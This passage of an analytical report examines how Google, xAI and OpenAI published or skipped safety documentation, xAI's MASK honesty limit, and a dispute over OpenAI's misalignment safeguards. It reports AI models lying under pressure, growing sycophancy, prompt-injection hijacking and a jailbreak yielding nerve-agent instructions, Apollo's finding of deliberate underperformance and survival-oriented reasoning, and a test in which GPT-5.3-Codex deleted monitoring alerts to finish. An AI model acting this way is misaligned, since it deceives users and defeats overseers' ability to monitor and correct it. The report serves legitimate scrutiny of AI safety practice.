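Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, said it was impossible to verify Google's safety commitments when the company published so little information, weeks late, according to Dataconomy (2025). Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project noted that Google's last report on dangerous-capability tests dated from June 2024 and covered a model announced that February. That delay was longer than this one. Google also had not yet published a report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model it had announced the previous week.

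Google had said it would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for particular purposes, such as coding or cybersecurity. Those versions can behave very differently from the original.

Google added information that people would have wanted in March. On 28 April it edited the card to mention "third party external testers", without naming them. It later published dangerous-capability results, including the biology scores that Reed and colleagues compared with those of human experts.

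OpenAI had also published a report late, releasing its system card for deep research weeks after the tool itself. But when a journalist at Transformer, a publication on AI policy, asked OpenAI about its testing, the company provided some information. The journalist could not think of a more significant model than Google's that a company had released without any safety information.

### The letter from parliamentarians

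On 29 August 2025 PauseAI's British branch released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. TIME counted 60 UK parliamentarians among the signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, while the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. The signatories accused the company of violating its international pledges and wrote that the March release "sets a dangerous precedent".

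Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AISI and other outside organisations were among those carrying out "rigorous safety checks" on Google's models, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But Google had also confirmed to TIME that AISI did not get access to the model before its release. Both statements can be true if AISI tested the model afterwards, but anyone who read only the statement to Fortune would probably assume that the government had checked the model before release.

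The accusation was partly right. In Seoul, companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had done its own tests, and the pledge did not require it to use AISI. PauseAI claims only that Google broke the "spirit" of this commitment. The Seoul text also sets no deadline for publishing results. The critics had a better case on another promise, to explain whether and how outsiders such as governments take part in risk assessment. Google did not answer a direct question about this in April, and its August statement naming AISI came more than four months later.

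By August the first card was four months old, so the letter can't have caused its publication. The journalists' questions in April may have sped up the card's release, although Google had promised a report before their article appeared.

### The updated Deep Think

Google handled its next major release better. It published a card for Gemini 3 Pro by the launch date, 18 November 2025, and a separate report on severe risks the same month. It also held back Deep Think, a mode that reasons much more before answering. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google promised that safety testers would get access to the mode before paying subscribers did.

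On 12 February 2026 Google released what it called a "major upgrade" to Deep Think. Subscribers to its Ultra plan and selected researchers and companies could use it that day. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported benchmark scores but did not mention safety testing. Google also published a methodology document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covered only performance.

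The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That gap overstates the improvement a little, because the upgrade used extra reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro did not. The previous Deep Think had scored 45.1%, The Independent reported in November, so the score still nearly doubled in three months.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), then in force, a new version of a model gets a further risk assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, publicly asked whether he had missed the system card. He complained that companies that disclose risks get scrutiny while those that publish nothing get "a free pass".

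The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, also reports that Google corrected its first statement. By his account, Google then took the position that its framework did not require new tests, but that it had run some anyway and would share them soon.

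On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this model all along, and that users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the model's predecessor.

### What is documented and what is inferred

Google's own publications now support the main inference. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as the "core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, lists the 84.6% score under "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026" and describes the mode as built on 3.1 Pro. Google's first answer was therefore wrong, or at best very misleading. The most charitable reading is that the spokesperson may have meant that 3.1 Pro is itself based on Gemini 3 Pro. But that would not make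 the old evaluations sufficient, and Google ran a full new set on 3.1 Pro.

Nobody outside Google has shown that the company skipped testing before it released Deep Think on 12 February, and its second answer implies that it did test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", but dates the results only to February 2026, so Google may have finished the tests before the release or in the week after it. A card published on 12 February would have settled the question.

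It is also doubtful that the missing card breached the framework. Version 3.0 required Google to assess a materially better model, but not to publish the assessment. Google planned to tell governments about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and would "consider" telling other organisations. Google's claim that the framework didn't require new tests is much weaker, because Google had advertised the upgrade as major. It could have relied on a clause that lets it skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", but it would then have had to explain why an assessment of a different model was still appropriate.

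Google may have missed a legal deadline. SB 53, which requires developers to publish a risk summary by the day they release a model, had been in force for six weeks. If Deep Think was running on a new model, Google's summary was seven days late. Gallagher does not accuse Google of breaking the law, and a court would have to decide whether giving subscribers a new mode counts as releasing the underlying model.

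Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with the critics. At the time, people still believed that Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning time. Brown argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computation could already get similar or better results from existing models. He thought developers should test each model at high levels of spending from the start, and that a mode like Deep Think would then add little risk. Mowshowitz replied that if Google's method was no better than what users could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such methods in November, and if it was better, it needed its own tests. He added that making a costly technique easy to use also makes it easier to misuse.

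Most of the upgraded Deep Think's gain over Gemini 3 Pro came from the new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on the same puzzles without Deep Think, which accounts for 46 of the 53.5 percentage points gained. Brown's general point is a good one, but it turned out to explain little of this case.

The safety results came a week late but were mostly reassuring. Google found that 3.1 Pro had reached none of the framework's capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, though users had no way of knowing this during the delay. In cybersecurity, the model had passed the alert threshold, an earlier warning line, as Gemini 3 Pro had, and Deep Think performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its cost. The model also solved three tests of situational awareness almost every time, which no earlier model had done consistently. These tests measure whether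 a model can work out facts about its own circumstances, such as how closely people are overseeing it.

### Google rewrites the trigger

Two months later Google changed the rule at the centre of the dispute. Version 3.0 called for a further risk assessment after any material increase in performance, because such an increase might undermine Google's reasons for considering the model safe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, calls for one only if there is a material increase and Google also believes that it could undermine those reasons.

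Google could defend its February position much more easily under the new wording. In the change log, Google says only that the new version includes "more detail on our risk management process", and it has not connected the edit to the Deep Think dispute. A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the clearer account of when Google reassesses a model but did not mention that the condition had narrowed. The reviewer noted that this was the only version Google had published without a press release.

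Other edits are improvements. Google now commits to checking for material changes at various points after a model's later rounds of training, and says it tries to account for computation spent on reasoning when it tests models, which is close to what Brown had asked for. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how strictly Google applies the second condition, which outsiders can't see.

### Has the timing improved?

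| Release | Available to users | First model card covering it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, without dangerous-capability results | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Upgraded Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |

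Google has become more punctual in publishing cards for its main models, though the evidence is weaker for later releases. Google DeepMind lists fifteen more Gemini cards dated between late February and November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October. The list gives the date of each card's latest update but not the model's launch date, so it doesn't show whether the cards were published on time.

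Google's cards still fall short in their coverage of model variants and in their detail. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had its own card in August 2025, but the February 2026 upgrade shared one that came a week late. Mowshowitz called that card "way better than nothing" but still unacceptable for a possible frontier model, because it only briefly summarizes the severe-risk tests. For more detail, Google refers readers to its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model.

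Google hasn't credited its critics with any of this. It said the Gemini 3 Pro card contained more essential information than earlier cards and that it hoped this would help developers. SB 53, which had already been signed, gave Google another reason to publish on time.

### Easy to prove and easy to fix

A critic can show that a model card is missing just by checking the model's release date and the company's website. The critic doesn't have to rerun a test or interpret a vague threshold, and the company can't reply that the critic lacks inside information. This is why journalists and members of parliament could make the complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the complaints about o1-preview's biology tests came from a specialist.

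A company that has already run the tests can easily fix a missing model card by publishing a summary, without delaying a release or adding a safeguard. A card published late, after criticism, is therefore weak evidence that the criticism made the model safer. A firm deadline does more for safety, because a company that must publish its results on release day has to finish testing by then.

Companies can technically meet a deadline for model cards by publishing very little, or avoid it by how they label a release. Google called one release an experiment and described another as an old model in a new mode. The Midas Project could prove within hours that the second release had no card of its own, but it wasn't clear that the release needed one until Google's announcement a week later.

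## xAI's honesty threshold and late framework

Elon Musk's company xAI was later than Google with its safety documents, but one of them contained a rule that anyone could check by comparing two numbers.

### From placeholders to a framework

xAI (2025) dated its draft framework 10 February, around the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. The draft listed eleven limits on benchmark scores, and every one was a placeholder with an example beside it. On MASK, a test of honesty, a model had to lie less than "X%" of the time, "e.g. <50%". xAI wrote that the plan covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. Gallagher says the draft consisted largely of placeholders, which is accurate for the limits but less so for the text on safeguards and emergencies.

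xAI's own three-month deadline for the fuller version passed on 10 May. The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed it, Dataconomy reported. The fuller version is dated 20 August, more than three months after that deadline and six months after the Seoul deadline.

In that version, xAI (2025) kept one of the eleven limits. Its condition for deploying a model was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The draft had given this limit as an example, and xAI does not explain in either document why 50% is the right figure.

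xAI also added a limit on misuse, which was that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders can't check this one, because the questions are private and xAI didn't say whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards. That omission matters a lot. In November xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions asked plainly, but 20% when they came with a prompt injection (text designed to override the system's instructions). One figure is below the limit and the other is well above it, although the model may refuse some of the questions that the filter misses.

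### Grok 4 without a card

xAI released Grok 4, its leading model, without a system card, and *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) drew attention to this on 17 July. xAI also had no framework that applied to the model. The terms of its February draft excluded Grok 4 because xAI had begun training the model around September 2024, as the company later disclosed.

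xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish the model's card and its safety framework until August. Zach Stein-Perlman examined both in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) and writes that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails" at release. If he is right, this lapse was more serious than Google's late cards, because Grok 4 outperformed human experts in xAI's own biology tests and the company was relying on safeguards to prevent misuse.

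In the card, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful questions, even under attack. About a week later, Stein-Perlman found that the model would explain how to make the nerve agent sarin if he simply asked, though it had stopped doing so by the time he published. xAI had also described testing Grok 4 in six languages, but in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) it admitted that the refusal tests in its earlier cards had used only the English prompts.

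Stein-Perlman also found that xAI had edited Grok 4's card without announcing the change. The first version named the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester, but xAI removed the name a day or two later and left the card's date unchanged. The card still cites "third-party testing" as evidence that the model's hacking abilities are below a professional's, but it no longer identifies the tester.

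### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

If a model gives a false answer, it may be lying or it may just be wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, separates the two in three steps:

1. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and records its answer.
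2. In a separate conversation, the tester asks about the same fact neutrally, to find out what the model believes.
3. A grader compares the answer with the belief.

In one example Stein-Perlman reproduces, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes has lied only if it answers no when asked neutrally, because a model that says yes both times is mistaken rather than dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on these questions but no more honest, so a developer can't assume that a better model will lie less.

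xAI reports the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The remainder isn't all honesty, because it includes refusals, evasions and questions on which the model has no settled belief. For Grok 2, an earlier model, Stein-Perlman gives figures of 63% lies, 14% honest answers and 23% everything else. A model could therefore meet xAI's limit while giving very few honest answers.

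### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. It reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI announced the model on 28 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1*, and made it available free in popular programming tools. In its launch post, xAI said it had already released the model quietly the week before, under the codename "sonic".

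According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but the card never mentions the threshold. xAI wrote there that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

This has some merit. The model was much weaker than Grok 4, solving 22.5% of a set of hacking challenges compared with Grok 4's 43%, and a dishonest model can do less damage if it is less capable. xAI also ran MASK without the software that normally connects the model to a programmer's files, so the score may not describe how the model behaves when it writes code. A clause in the framework might have covered the release, because it allowed that the benefits of some releases might outweigh the risks a single benchmark had revealed.

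But xAI didn't invoke that clause or say what the benefits were. The clause gives the example of releasing a model to trusted parties for cyber defence, which is very different from offering one free to the public. The rule made no exception for weak models or for coding. In the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and gave this as its reason for running the honesty test.

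Gallagher and Stein-Perlman both reject the idea that dishonesty is less worrying in a coding model. A coding agent edits files and runs commands with little supervision, and its user often relies on its account of what it did. Their objection is sound, but a question about mammoths is a poor test of whether an agent lies about its work. xAI later built a better one, FalseClaimBench, which checks whether an agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. It published Grok 4.5's results on this test in July 2026.

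Judging by the published text, xAI broke its rule, or at best used an exception without saying so. The immediate danger was probably small, but xAI had an obvious remedy to try first. Six days earlier, it had said its main safeguard against deception in Grok 4 was an honesty instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). xAI doesn't say in the coding model's card whether it tried this.

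### The scores that followed

| Model | Date of card | MASK dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version |
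| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | 1.90%, with new grading |

Grok 4 Fast also went over the limit in its non-reasoning mode. It was a general-purpose model, so xAI couldn't have used the argument about coding. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the limit either. Gallagher's article covers the models released just before and after Grok 4 Fast but not this score.

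The same card contradicts the framework on another point. xAI said in the framework that it used the system prompt to instruct its models not to deceive users, but it said in the card that the prompt deployed with Grok 4 Fast contained no such explicit instruction. When xAI added one, the rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning. Without reasoning, it fell from 63% to 54%, which was still over the limit.

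Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by one percentage point, with a dishonesty rate of 49% (which Gallagher mistakenly calls an "honesty rate"). With 1,000 questions asked once each, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the result doesn't establish that the model's true rate was below half. xAI wrote in the card that honesty training had reduced the model's lying. That may be true compared with an earlier stage of training, but both versions of Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4.

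Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion, rose much more, from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% and 23% for the two versions of Grok 4.1. The framework lists sycophancy as a warning sign for loss of control but sets no limit for it. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported both changes. Gizmodo asked xAI for comment for its article *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* and got an automatic reply.

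### Is one benchmark enough?

Stein-Perlman's main objection to the rule is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. Like MIRI, he worries most about a model that hides its own goals and behaves well in tests, and such a model would pass. MASK mostly measures whether instructions can get a model to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of MASK question, one of which asks the model to produce disinformation. A model that complies is too obedient, which is a different problem from having its own goals.

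xAI's own explanation for the 71.9% fits this criticism. It suggested that part of the cause was safety training that taught the model to answer every request without clear criminal intent. The effect of the honesty instruction on Grok 4 Fast fits it too, since one added passage cut the score by more than half and left the underlying model unchanged. If xAI had used that passage to meet the limit, it would have reduced some everyday lying but learned little about what the model might do when it had a reason to ignore instructions.

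It is also unclear whether the model is really lying in these scenarios. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post found it absurd to expect a modern model to think it works for a zoo rather than notice that it is taking a test. xAI acknowledged in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

A high score can be a good reason to investigate further, but xAI's rule used a low score to show that the risk was acceptable, and a low score isn't enough to show that. Stein-Perlman preferred audits that put a model in many realistic situations and look for bad behaviour, along with controls that limit the damage if the audits miss something.

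xAI has moved some way in this direction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit for sabotage and other harmful behaviour, and says that outside evaluators checked an early version for deception and scheming, though it doesn't name them or give their findings. Some of the published results are uncomfortable. When the audit used system prompts that encouraged misuse, the model went along 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. In a separate test, instructions hidden in material the model was reading hijacked it in 33% of attempts. Grok 4's card had given 2% on the same benchmark, but xAI didn't print the two figures side by side.

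### The rule disappears

xAI hadn't replied to Stein-Perlman when he reposted his critique a week later. It did not withdraw the coding model or acknowledge a breach in the cards that followed. When xAI (2025) reissued the framework on 30 December to comply with SB 53, it kept the MASK rule word for word, along with the clause about benefits outweighing risks.

xAI (2026) then replaced the framework with a new one, effective 30 June and organised around the European Union's Code of Practice. The MASK limit and the 1-in-20 limit are both gone. The new text promises that xAI will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and refers to risk tiers without giving any numbers for them. It doesn't explain why xAI removed the two limits. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change, which xAI may have provided elsewhere.

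Two weeks later, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 described its MASK score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The card is dated six days after the launch that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. xAI had also changed the grading so that a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This answers the objection about the zoo, although xAI credits nobody for it. xAI hasn't published scores for the same model under both grading methods, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% comes from greater honesty and how much from the new grading. The next card, xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, reports 1.90% in a version corrected five days after the card's original date.

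Critics have long asked developers for numerical limits, and this one made a breach easy to identify. Stein-Perlman identified it within days without inside information, and xAI couldn't plausibly claim that 71.9% was less than half. But the limit did not stop the release, and nobody outside xAI had the power to stop it. SB 53 could have changed that, but it took effect after both scores had exceeded the limit, and xAI deleted the limit six months later.

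## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over misalignment safeguards

The first complaint under SB 53 concerned whether OpenAI had followed a rule that, unlike xAI's honesty limit, contained no number. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends largely on whether a phrase in one column of a table also limits a requirement in the next column.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards its framework required at that level. These safeguards protect against a model that acts deceptively or against its developer's intentions, whereas misuse safeguards protect against malicious users.

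### How OpenAI reached the High rating

OpenAI uses three tests as warning signs: solving professional-level hacking puzzles, exploiting flaws in real web applications, and attacking a simulated network from start to finish. Every earlier model had failed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised this decision while criticising much else about the release.

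OpenAI wrote that the rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and the safeguards it described in detail were against misuse. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was holding back full automated access to the model and reserving the most sensitive uses for vetted security professionals. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests and built a two-stage monitor to catch them. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the monitor. For misalignment, OpenAI listed work that was still under way.

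### The text of the requirement

The rule comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the previous April. For each danger, a table sets out the capability threshold, the risk that comes with it and the safeguards. The row for High in cybersecurity contains the following:

| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
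| Associated risk of severe harm | Malicious users can launch many more attacks. Also, "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment"; contributions to cyberdefence |

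Taken by itself, the safeguards column requires OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in cybersecurity and widely used inside the company. It doesn't mention autonomy. The words about autonomy are in the risk column, where they qualify the second risk.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy in a separate table of "research categories", which are abilities it studies but has not yet given their own thresholds. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". If such a model is also High or Critical in any of the main categories, OpenAI lists requiring a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response".

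### The case for OpenAI's reading

OpenAI says it meant to require the safeguards only for a model that has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. The purpose of the safeguards supports this claim. In the cybersecurity row, only the second risk could come from a misaligned model, and that risk depends on autonomy. A model that can break out of a sandbox but soon loses track of its plan is unlikely to defeat the company's oversight.

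The framework's method supports the same conclusion. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and chooses them by first identifying how the harm could plausibly happen in a given deployment. If the harm can't happen without long-range autonomy, a model that lacks that ability needs no protection against it. The entry in the research table also supports this conclusion, because OpenAI names the same combination of abilities there as the trigger for a report.

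An independent review also supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear. On the day the framework came out, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that they might apply only alongside long-range autonomy. He was not trying to defend OpenAI, which he called "very untrustworthy on AI safety" in the same post. His review is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse a release. But it also means the problem had been public for almost ten months when OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear.

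### The case for the critics' reading

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", Nolan reported. Mowshowitz agreed and added that the policy was right as written. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the language was clear, according to Gallagher.

The wording of the safeguards column favours the critics' reading. The column specifies misuse safeguards for external deployment and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy there too. The critics' reading also gives each table a distinct purpose. The cybersecurity row covers models with dangerous hacking abilities, and the research table adds autonomous models that are High in another area, such as biology, where the main table doesn't require misalignment safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement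 in the cybersecurity row mostly repeats the research table. That is possible, because the research table lists only potential responses and OpenAI may have wanted to make one of them a requirement.

An appendix to the framework is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. It lists five claims, one or more of which OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. OpenAI can support the first, "Lack of Autonomous Capability", with evaluations of long-range autonomy showing that the model can't act alone. But if the requirement applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model subject to it could use this claim. The claim makes sense if the requirement applies first and OpenAI then meets it by showing that the model isn't autonomous. OpenAI could reply that the appendix is only illustrative, but it would still be hard to name a model that needed the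 claim and could use it.

The critics therefore have the better reading of the text, but Stein-Perlman's footnote suggests that a careful reader could have doubted it.

The appendix also brings the two readings closer in practice, because long-range autonomy matters on both. They differ when nobody knows whether a model has it. On the critics' reading, OpenAI must either have evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously or establish one of four other claims: that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch and stop harmful actions, or that restricted permissions make such actions impossible. OpenAI would then set out its case in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's reading, it doesn't have to do any of this until it decides that the model is autonomous.

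### What OpenAI admitted about its safeguards

In the system card, OpenAI said it had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex for five months. The monitoring covered all use through standard tools, but it was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed a model's actions only after they happened, so it could reveal a harmful action but not stop one. For this reason OpenAI wrote that the monitoring was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

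That sentence is the most important evidence in the complaint. Gallagher cautiously paraphrases it as an acknowledgement that the measures "may not appear" to meet the standard, but OpenAI's own wording was more direct. The framework lists asynchronous monitoring as a possible safeguard, so OpenAI could have tried to argue that it had done enough, but it argued instead that it wasn't required to have the safeguards.

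OpenAI also had some evidence for the claim about good values. It wrote that its monitoring suggested a "low propensity for misalignment", and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour. But Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. On Apollo's tests of sabotage, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these. However, the tasks were short and Apollo had told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the score doesn't show whether the model could work alone for long or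 would choose to cause harm.

### Could the model work alone for long?

OpenAI admitted that it did "not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy". It relied on substitutes and named one, TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. It didn't give the model's score in the card or say what score would have been too high. Mowshowitz gives the score as 77.3%, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day. A 13-point rise over GPT-5.2-Codex on the one test OpenAI named is weak evidence that the new model lacked long-range autonomy, unless OpenAI had a higher, unpublished threshold in mind.

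Other results in the card suggest that the model is more autonomous than its predecessors. It completed 12 of 15 attacks on the simulated network, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. One of the new successes required the model to keep control of a machine over an unreliable connection, through much trial and error. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". Later in the card, the company said it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy a rogue model would need. The two statements are compatible, despite some tension, because a model can improve and still fall short of that level. The model also needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass, so a pass isn't evidence of reliability.

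In another scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. OpenAI had asked it to carry out an attack, so this was not misalignment. But defeating a monitoring system is the other part of the risk in the cybersecurity row, and the model had shown some skill at it.

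The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, also had early access and found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". OpenAI doesn't say how much guidance the centre's experts gave, so this is stronger evidence that the model can keep working for a long time than that it can work without help.

The best evidence in OpenAI's favor came from Irregular, a security company that ran the model through CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multistage attacks under realistic constraints and recover when the situation is not what it expected. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, the model was not very autonomous. It sometimes stopped early, often because it had asked for hints or given up against instructions, and the testers had to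 make it continue.

CyScenarioBench is closer to OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy than TerminalBench, but OpenAI didn't cite it in its passage on autonomy. OpenAI also didn't report how many challenges the benchmark contained or how earlier models had done on it. As with one of the biology tests for o1-preview, the scenarios may be harder than a damaging attack on a typical target, so a model that fails them could still be capable of such an attack.

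METR had measured autonomy more directly in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It found an improvement in line with the existing trend and judged that, if the trend held, further development over the next six months would pose low risk for the threats it was considering. GPT-5.3-Codex came out within that period, which gives OpenAI some support, but METR was not applying OpenAI's definition and warned that it couldn't rule out a break in the trend. The Midas Project drew the opposite conclusion from tests of autonomy, pointing out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. But outperforming other models doesn't show that a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI hadn't set one.

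The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Mowshowitz argues that this uncertainty alone puts OpenAI in breach, even on OpenAI's own reading of the rule. OpenAI couldn't rule out either High ability in cybersecurity or long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model had only the first. After OpenAI's Noam Brown criticised the improvised reasoning behind Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6, Calvin asked why the same criticism did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's decision on autonomy.

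This is a convincing argument about safety, because if a company's only reason for going without a safeguard is that a model lacks some ability, it should have a decent test for that ability. It is weaker as an argument that OpenAI broke its framework, which lets OpenAI use "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The framework has no general rule that an ability counts as present if OpenAI can't rule it out. OpenAI chose to make that assumption for cybersecurity as a precaution.

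### OpenAI's reply, and Fortune's changes to its story

OpenAI had set out its main defence in a system card note before anyone complained. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI therefore knew on release day that its published text could lead people to expect safeguards it didn't have. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This criticism is fair, and OpenAI could easily have made the change, since SB 53 allows it. But an amendment would also have made it public that OpenAI was narrowing a safeguard the same week it became required, much as Anthropic had done with its insider exception.

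An OpenAI spokesperson denied any breach of the law and told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations" and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI hadn't mentioned the group's involvement in the card's discussion of autonomy. That involvement suggests that OpenAI made a deliberate decision rather than overlooking the rule, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the decision, since they can't see what evidence the group had or whether any members disagreed.

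The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but would not say whether it was investigating.

Fortune changed its story on the day it appeared and listed the changes at the end. It moved OpenAI's denial nearer the top, rewrote the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim, and explained that OpenAI had meant the note in the system card to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. These edits made the article fairer to OpenAI, but Fortune didn't withdraw the allegation or correct any of the facts behind it.

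### What outsiders could not establish

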